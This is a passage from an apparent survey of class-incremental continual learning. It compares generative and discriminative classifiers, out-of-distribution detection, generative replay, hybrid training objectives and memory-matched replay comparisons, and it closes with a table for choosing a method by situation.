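After each task, the method fits the same kind of Weibull distribution to each class, using the largest distances between the class's z values and their average. For a new z, each class's distribution gives the probability that z is too far from that average to belong to the class. The lowest of these probabilities is the outlier probability.

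At test time, the method rejects inputs whose outlier probability is too high. During replay, it draws random values of z, discards those with an outlier probability above 1%, and decodes the rest into training examples of old classes. Without this filter, the decoder would turn the many draws that fall between classes into ambiguous images.

To test detection, Mundt and colleagues trained the model on all of Fashion-MNIST at once and set each threshold to accept 95% of held-out clothing images. The table shows the share of outliers flagged by three of the model's scores, and by the same distance score in a separate discriminative network. AudioMNIST contains spoken digits converted into images.

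| Outliers | Entropy of the label | Reconstruction error | Distance in z | Distance, separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.9% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| AudioMNIST | 61.9% | 63.0% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 99.7% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| SVHN | 37.9% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 73.9% |

The reconstruction error detected almost none of the handwritten digits, much like the likelihoods of image models. Distances in z worked on every dataset and again detected many more photographs than distances in a discriminative network.

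For continual learning, Mundt and colleagues split each of three datasets into five tasks of two classes each. The results with an autoregressive decoder come from the 2022 version of the paper, which has the same title.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AudioMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 20.3% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Separate VAE and classifier, replay | 96.6% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
| Single model, unfiltered replay | 64.3% | 58.8% | 81.5% |
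| Single model, filtered replay | 93.2% | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Autoregressive decoder, unfiltered replay | 83.6% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Autoregressive decoder, filtered replay | 96.8% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| Single model, all old data kept | 99.3% | 89.2% | 97.9% |

Filtering improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 6 to 29 points. The filter may have a drawback over longer sequences, since it can also discard values of z that correspond to rare but genuine members of a class.

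Mundt and colleagues did not test outlier rejection after the model had learned several tasks in sequence. Their outliers also came from other datasets, and a new kind of garment would probably be much harder to detect than a photograph or a spoken digit.

### Errors that grow with the sequence

Even with perfect density models, adding classes changes the effect of a threshold. Suppose a learner knows classes A and B, then adds C, with mean 8, before a new class D, with mean 6, arrives. The three known classes are equally frequent. The table shows how adding C affects the detector.

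| Known classes | Threshold on log p(x) | False alarms | Inputs of D flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2.96 | 5% | 64% |
| A, B and C | −2.96 | 15% | 42% |
| A, B and C | −3.31 | 5% | 8% |

With three classes, A and B each contribute a third of p(x) instead of half, so their inputs have lower densities and the old threshold rejects many of the less typical ones. Lowering the threshold restores the 5% rate, but D now lies between two known classes, and the classifier assigns most of D's inputs to B or C. A new class can never increase an input's distance to the nearest class mean, so a threshold on that distance avoids the extra false alarms but may accept more outliers as classes are added.

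Resetting the threshold also requires inputs from known classes to measure false alarms, but the learner no longer has the inputs from earlier classes. If its density models are accurate, it could generate replacements by sampling from the models.

Another problem for discriminative learners is that they become less confident about old classes. In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined four class-incremental methods with 15 detectors on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They found that low confidence makes old classes look like outliers, while overconfidence on real outliers makes the learner assign them to known classes. With the replay method iCaRL, the AUROCs of four representative detectors fell as the learner added classes.

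They remedy this by training an extra output layer on blended images. Blends of two new classes serve as artificial outliers, and blends of stored old images with new ones serve as more examples of the old classes. They don't make outliers from the stored images because these tend to be typical of their class, and outliers made from them would make the region treated as that class too small to include its other members.

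*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* also reports more false alarms on older tasks. It uses the next task's classes as the outliers, which is closer to real novelty detection than using a different dataset. The classifier's output layer represents each feature by a row of Gaussian-shaped functions, which the proposed method makes narrower for older tasks. The response to an old class then falls off faster with distance, which helps separate members of that class from nearby outliers.

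The largest benchmark so far, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested more than 450 combinations of learners and detectors on CIFAR-100, treating the classes of later tasks as outliers. The table shows some of its results for the maximum softmax probability. Accuracy is the average over all stages with ten tasks. DynamicER enlarges its network for each task.

| Learner | Accuracy | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
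|---|---|---|---|---|
| All old data kept | 76.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Replay | 54.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 45.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| DynamicER | 59.6% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

Novelty detection got worse with more tasks for the three continual learners but not for the learner that kept all its data, so the decline comes from learning the tasks in sequence. DynamicER classified more accurately than LwF but was worse at detecting new classes. Kim and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs from learned tasks, so this result doesn't contradict it.

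Training with a large set of unrelated images as example outliers raised the AUROC of replay with ten tasks from 64.8% to 71.7% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. The same training severely reduced the accuracy of several other learners.

Simple scores based on the network's outputs were the most reliable across learners, while the Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost all combinations. The benchmark paper attributes this to feature drift. The Mahalanobis distance did best with iCaRL, which classifies by comparing features with class means. The benchmark did not include tests of it on a frozen pretrained network, whose features do not drift.

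## Combining the two kinds of classifier and choosing between them

A density model can help a discriminative classifier without making the decisions itself, and training a density model with a label loss can make it more accurate. With separate density models, the learner can add a class without any data from the old classes, but these combinations usually lose that advantage.

### Generative replay

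In generative replay, the learner takes these steps when a new task arrives:

1. It saves a frozen copy of the current generator and classifier.
2. It draws images of old classes from the frozen generator and labels them with the frozen classifier.
3. It trains the classifier on these images together with the new ones.
4. It trains the generator on the same mixture.
5. It deletes the frozen copies and the new data.

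Replaying generated examples counters task confusion as well as forgetting, just as replaying real ones does, but the generator's errors build up from task to task. If each round of copying spoils 5% of a class's usable images, only 63% of the first task's images are still usable by the tenth task.

Lavda, Ramapuram and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Classification Learning Using Generative Models*, combined the generator and the classifier in one VAE-based model. They trained it on five tasks, each containing all ten MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled differently. Accuracy stayed high with replay, but without it dropped sharply at the second task. However, the tasks all had the same ten labels, so the model never had to distinguish between classes from different tasks.

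Photographs are much harder to generate than digits, so some methods generate features instead. In *Looking Through the Past*, Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, froze it, and used a VAE to generate its output features. The generated features differed noticeably from real ones, but passing them through the old encoder and decoder several times before replay reduced the difference, up to a point. This step and two extra loss terms made the method more accurate than brain-inspired replay, on which it builds. But once the features are frozen, LDA and ridge regression can keep exact sums of the real ones. A generator is then worthwhile only if it supports a classifier accurate enough to make up for the generator's errors.

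*Trajectory Replay* (2026) compares two ways of using an old diffusion model to train a new one when classes are learned in sequence. Training on the old model's finished images did far worse than distillation, in which the new model learns to reproduce the old model's noise predictions on replayed images.

A generator can produce any number of examples without more storage. In a test on detecting manipulated faces, *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) found that 500 generated images per earlier task were more varied than 500 stored ones. But the two methods may use different amounts of memory, because generating images requires storing the generator.

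### Replay from a generator trained elsewhere

A learner can avoid forgetting in the generator by using a pretrained one and never updating it. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) does this with Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model. Another model writes captions for the real training images, and the learner later generates images of old classes from those captions.

At first this worked badly. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, accuracy averaged over all stages was 33.3%, against 24.7% for training with no remedy for forgetting. The classifier could still separate the classes within each task, but it assigned most real images of old classes to the newest task. It had been trained on generated images of old classes and real images of new ones, so it had learned to treat a realistic style as a sign of a new class.

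This effect can be strong. Suppose one feature measures content, with mean 0 for an old class and 2 for a new one, and another measures style, with mean 0 for generated images and 4 for real ones. Both have variance 1 and are independent within each class. LDA trained on generated old images and real new ones gives content a weight of 2 and style a weight of 4. It then assigns 91% of the old class's real images to the new class. If it used content alone, it would misclassify 16% of them.

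The paper's method, DREAM, also generates images of the new classes, for which real images are still available. It compares the two sets to find the directions in feature space that distinguish real images from generated ones. DREAM centres the real and generated features separately, then shrinks their components in five of these directions by 80%. Together with a loss that pulls generated features towards real class averages, this raised accuracy from 33.3% to 69.7%. Removing the five directions completely gave only 56.9%, probably because they also carry information about the classes.

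With the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 32.7% without the correction and 68.8% with it, almost the same as with Qwen-Image, so image quality was not the main problem.

DREAM came close to joint training (70.5% on average) and to the best method with stored images in the comparison (70.0%). SEED, which has neither stored images nor a generator, reached 62.0%. However, the text-to-image models had almost certainly seen pictures of most CIFAR-100 classes in their own training, so DREAM's advantage over SEED comes partly from outside knowledge, and the result doesn't show that a generator could learn these classes in sequence.

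### Adding a label term to a density model

Another combination keeps the density model as the classifier but gives the labels more weight in training. The learner maximises

log p(x) + λ log p(y|x)

When the label weight λ is 1, this is the ordinary generative objective, log p(x,y), and larger values make training more discriminative. On CIFAR-10, a very large λ made Fetaya and colleagues' normalizing flow far more accurate at classification but worsened its density estimates.

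Lavda and colleagues derive a related objective that adds the ELBO and the average of log p(y|z) with equal weight, where z stands for the VAE's latent variables. Their model predicts the label directly from z, whereas the flow classifies by comparing class densities.

For a classifier that does compare densities, any λ above 1 makes old classes vulnerable again. Let ℓ_k = log p(x|k) + log p(k). The objective then equals

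ℓ_y + (λ − 1)(ℓ_y − log Σ_k exp ℓ_k)

Its derivative with respect to ℓ_k for a wrong class k is −(λ − 1) p(k|x). This is zero when λ = 1, so each example affects only the model of its own class. When λ > 1, each new example lowers the density of every old class at that point.

Suppose the two-Gaussian classifier, with means 0 for A and 4 for B, learns a class C with mean 6, using λ = 2. Once C's model has been added, B has a posterior probability of about 12% at x = 6. The gradient at that point pushes B's mean down, away from C, and there are no examples of B to pull it back.

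Freezing the old models solves only part of the problem. The derivative for the correct class is 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − p(y|x)), so the examples of the new class C that most resemble the old class B get extra weight. C's model then shifts towards B, and the classifier assigns some of B's inputs to C. To balance this, the learner needs stored or generated examples of B. Chen, Inouye and Gao avoided needing old data by contrasting only classes within the same task, but this doesn't train the classifier to tell old classes from new ones.

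Energy-based classifiers take an input and a candidate label together and output an energy E(x,y), which is low when the two match. The energy is used like −log p(x,y) but need not correspond to a normalised density. Training lowers the energy of the correct pair and raises the energies of pairs with wrong labels. If the wrong labels come only from the current task, training doesn't directly raise the energies of old classes, though it can still change them through shared parameters. It also never compares old classes with new ones.

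### Mixtures of Gaussians trained with their features

Korycki and Krawczyk (2023), in *Class-Incremental Mixture of Gaussians for Deep Continual Learning*, describe each class by several Gaussians and train them together with the network that computes the features. Likelihood alone is not enough to train such a network, because it could map every input to the same point and give that point a very high density under every class. They therefore minimise, for each class c,

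−F_c + β max(τ, R_c)

F_c is the average log-density of the class's examples under their own Gaussians, and R_c is their average log-density under the closest other class. The second term pushes classes apart. The floor τ stops the network from lowering the loss indefinitely by increasing the distance instead of fitting the data. A similar term keeps the Gaussians within a class from coinciding.

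R_c compares classes, so the method needs old examples. Korycki and Krawczyk stored 128 or 256 per class. The mixture's accuracy, averaged over their datasets, was within about 3 points of ordinary replay's and about 4 points below iCaRL's, so the density model did not improve accuracy here.

With frozen features, the mixture could be trained without the comparison between classes or the stored examples. It then came within about 10 points of joint training and beat the other methods on three of four datasets. But those methods had only about one stored example per class, and the evaluation did not include LDA or ridge regression. In two of the four cases, the feature network had already been trained on all the classes.

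The best number of Gaussians depends on the data. Going from one to ten per class raised accuracy on house numbers from 48.6% to 74.4% but lowered it on MNIST from 98.9% to 93.9%. Full covariance matrices did much worse than separate variances for each feature, reaching 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 57.8%. Korycki and Krawczyk suspect that gradient descent has trouble fitting so many parameters. Full matrices helped in FeCAM, which computes them directly from frozen features.

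Training the mixture with ordinary cross-entropy gave similar accuracy in many cases, but the Gaussians often did not match the data. A hybrid can therefore classify well even when its densities are useless for detecting outliers.

### Stored examples at equal cost

Replay of real examples is the strongest discriminative method when the learner is allowed to keep old data. Its accuracy depends mainly on how many examples it keeps. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) varied the memory size on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. DER adds a network for each task, and FOSTER doubles the size of the model. Weight Space Consolidation, the paper's own method, adds two steps to replay. Early in each task, it moves less important weights partway back to their old values, and it then averages the weights over the rest of training.

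| Method | 20 images per class | 80 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| DER | 64.0% | 70.1% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| FOSTER | 66.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 77.7% |
| Retraining from scratch for each task | 46.2% | – | 70.0% | 78.9% |

The best method beats plain replay by almost 18 points with 20 images per class, but by only 2 points with 400, which is 80% of the data. FOSTER also takes four to five times as long to train as plain replay. Cho and colleagues argue that computing time is usually the scarcer resource, since a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 processors costs more than $30 an hour. All 40,000 images in the last column would need only about 123 MB of storage.

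Comparisons at equal memory depend on how researchers count memory. *Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025) reports that a replay method with 2,000 CIFAR-100 images uses 301.1 MB. That is 150,528 bytes per image, the size of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. At their original size of 32 by 32 pixels, the same images would need about 6 MB.

In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted all the memory each method needs beyond its main network. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB, which is enough to store about two thirds of the training images. On the harder CIFAR-100, RanPAC, which uses ridge regression on pretrained features, reached 90.6% with 16 MB. However, the count leaves out RanPAC's pretrained network, which takes about 340 MB, and iCaRL started from random weights. The comparison therefore mainly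 shows the value of pretraining.

The same problem affects their test in which each method saw the data only once. RanPAC scored 88.1% on CIFAR-100, while the best replay method trained from scratch scored 24.7%.

A fairer test gives replay the same pretrained features. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a discriminative output layer on frozen features of ImageNet images, with 100 classes per task. Replay with 0.3% of the data, about four examples per class, reached 30% accuracy. The paper's method reached 60% with the same memory and 74% with 2% of the data, compared with 77.6% for joint training.

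The method replaces stored examples with artificial feature vectors, chosen so that the loss on them has nearly the same curvature as the loss on the old data. Such vectors can reproduce the old loss exactly for squared error, much as the running sums of ridge regression do, but only approximately for logistic regression.

Jung and colleagues did not compare their method with LDA. With 768 features, typical for such networks, LDA's shared covariance matrix and 1,000 class means take as much space as 1,768 feature vectors. That is less than half the smaller memory they tested, and LDA's sums are exact.

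Regularisation can also outperform replay. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared replay with EWC on CIFAR-100, storing up to 6,200 images for replay, which took about as much memory as EWC's extra parameters on a small network. At every memory size, replay did better on the larger ResNets and EWC did better on the small network. EWC's poor class-incremental results elsewhere suggest that its result on the small network is an exception.

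One result favours replay over frozen features more clearly. Li and colleagues used LibContinual to test learners on five small image collections, first with one collection per task and then with all the classes shuffled across tasks. The final accuracy of iCaRL, a replay method, barely changed, from 81.2% to 81.8%, but RanPAC's fell from 87.1% to 58.0%. They attribute the drop to RanPAC's fixed random projection. However, neither the projection nor the sums RanPAC accumulates depend on how the classes are grouped. A more likely cause is that RanPAC adapts its network to the first task and then freezes it. If so, skipping this adaptation when early tasks are unrepresentative should prevent most of the drop.

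### Choosing by circumstance

The table lists the option best supported by the evidence in each situation. Several situations can apply at once, and the first three usually matter most for accuracy.

| Situation | Favoured option | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good pretrained network | LDA or ridge regression on frozen features | Strong |
| No pretrained network, storing data allowed | Replay of many real examples | Strong |
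| No pretrained network, storing data not allowed | Gaussians corrected for feature drift, or separate class models for small problems | Moderate |
| Many classes or little memory | LDA with a shared covariance matrix | Strong if the features are good |
| Fast predictions | Any method that runs one network once | Strong |
| Rejecting unknown inputs | Distances to class Gaussians on frozen features | Weak |
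| Deleting a class | A separate model for each class | Follows from the design, untested |

With a pretrained network, LDA and ridge regression can match or nearly match joint training when the features suit the data. The order of the classes doesn't affect their results. On McDonnell and colleagues' cars and artistic renderings, where the features fit less well, training the whole network on all the data was about 9 points better. Replay with fine-tuning is worth considering in such cases if the user may store data and has enough compute for the training. The choice between LDA and ridge regression depends less on forgetting than on other needs, such as a density or adjustable class frequencies.

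When storing data is permitted and there is no pretrained network, replay improves steadily with memory, and simple versions are enough once the memory is large. With a small memory, more elaborate methods are worth the added complexity. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) notes that methods that store a fixed number of examples per class often need up to 100 per class to stay competitive.

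If the rules forbid storing data, the best choice depends on the size of the problem. On small image datasets, separate VAEs beat generative replay, even when the replayed images came from the same VAEs. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, Gaussians corrected for feature drift reached about 50% accuracy, as did ridge regression with similar corrections. Replay from a pretrained text-to-image model is promising if the model can already generate images of the classes, but the evidence comes mainly from one study. This method also needs captions of the old images, and those captions may contain private information.

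**Number of classes and memory.** With 768 features and 1,000 classes, a shared covariance matrix and the class means take up about 5 MB, at four bytes per number. A separate matrix for each class would need 2.4 GB. Ridge regression uses one matrix for all classes, but random projections make it large. It takes up 16 MB with 2,000 projected features and 400 MB with 10,000. In the LibContinual comparison, increasing RanPAC's memory from 16 MB to 439 MB raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet only from 88.3% to 89.6%. For signals with few dimensions, such as muscle recordings, even separate matrices take very little memory.

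LDA, ridge regression and replay predict quickly because they run one network once and then compute a score for each class, which takes little compute. Separate VAEs and autoregressive or diffusion classifiers are slower because they run a large model for every candidate class, often several times. The image models take at least a thousand times as long, so they are impractical for most applications that need fast predictions, even if they are accurate.

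**Rejecting unknown inputs.** LDA provides an outlier score without extra storage, and frozen features prevent the drift that makes such scores unreliable. However, the evidence for using them together comes from separate experiments. Replay users can start with the maximum softmax probability, but its AUROC for new CIFAR-100 classes was only about 65%. Users should test either detector on realistic new classes before relying on it.

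A user may have to remove a class, for example because a person withdraws consent to the use of their recordings. If each class has a separate model, the user can delete that class's model and its class frequency. The resulting classifier is the same as one that was never trained on the class, provided the shared features weren't trained on it either.

Deleting a class's mean from LDA stops the classifier from predicting that class, but the class's scatter remains in the shared covariance matrix. The learner can subtract this scatter only if it kept a separate scatter matrix for the class or still has the class's data. Ridge regression has the same problem with its Gram matrix.

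Deleting a class's stored examples and output weights from a network trained with replay leaves traces of the class in the hidden layers. Removing those traces reliably requires retraining the network without the class. With generative replay, the user would have to retrain the generator as well.
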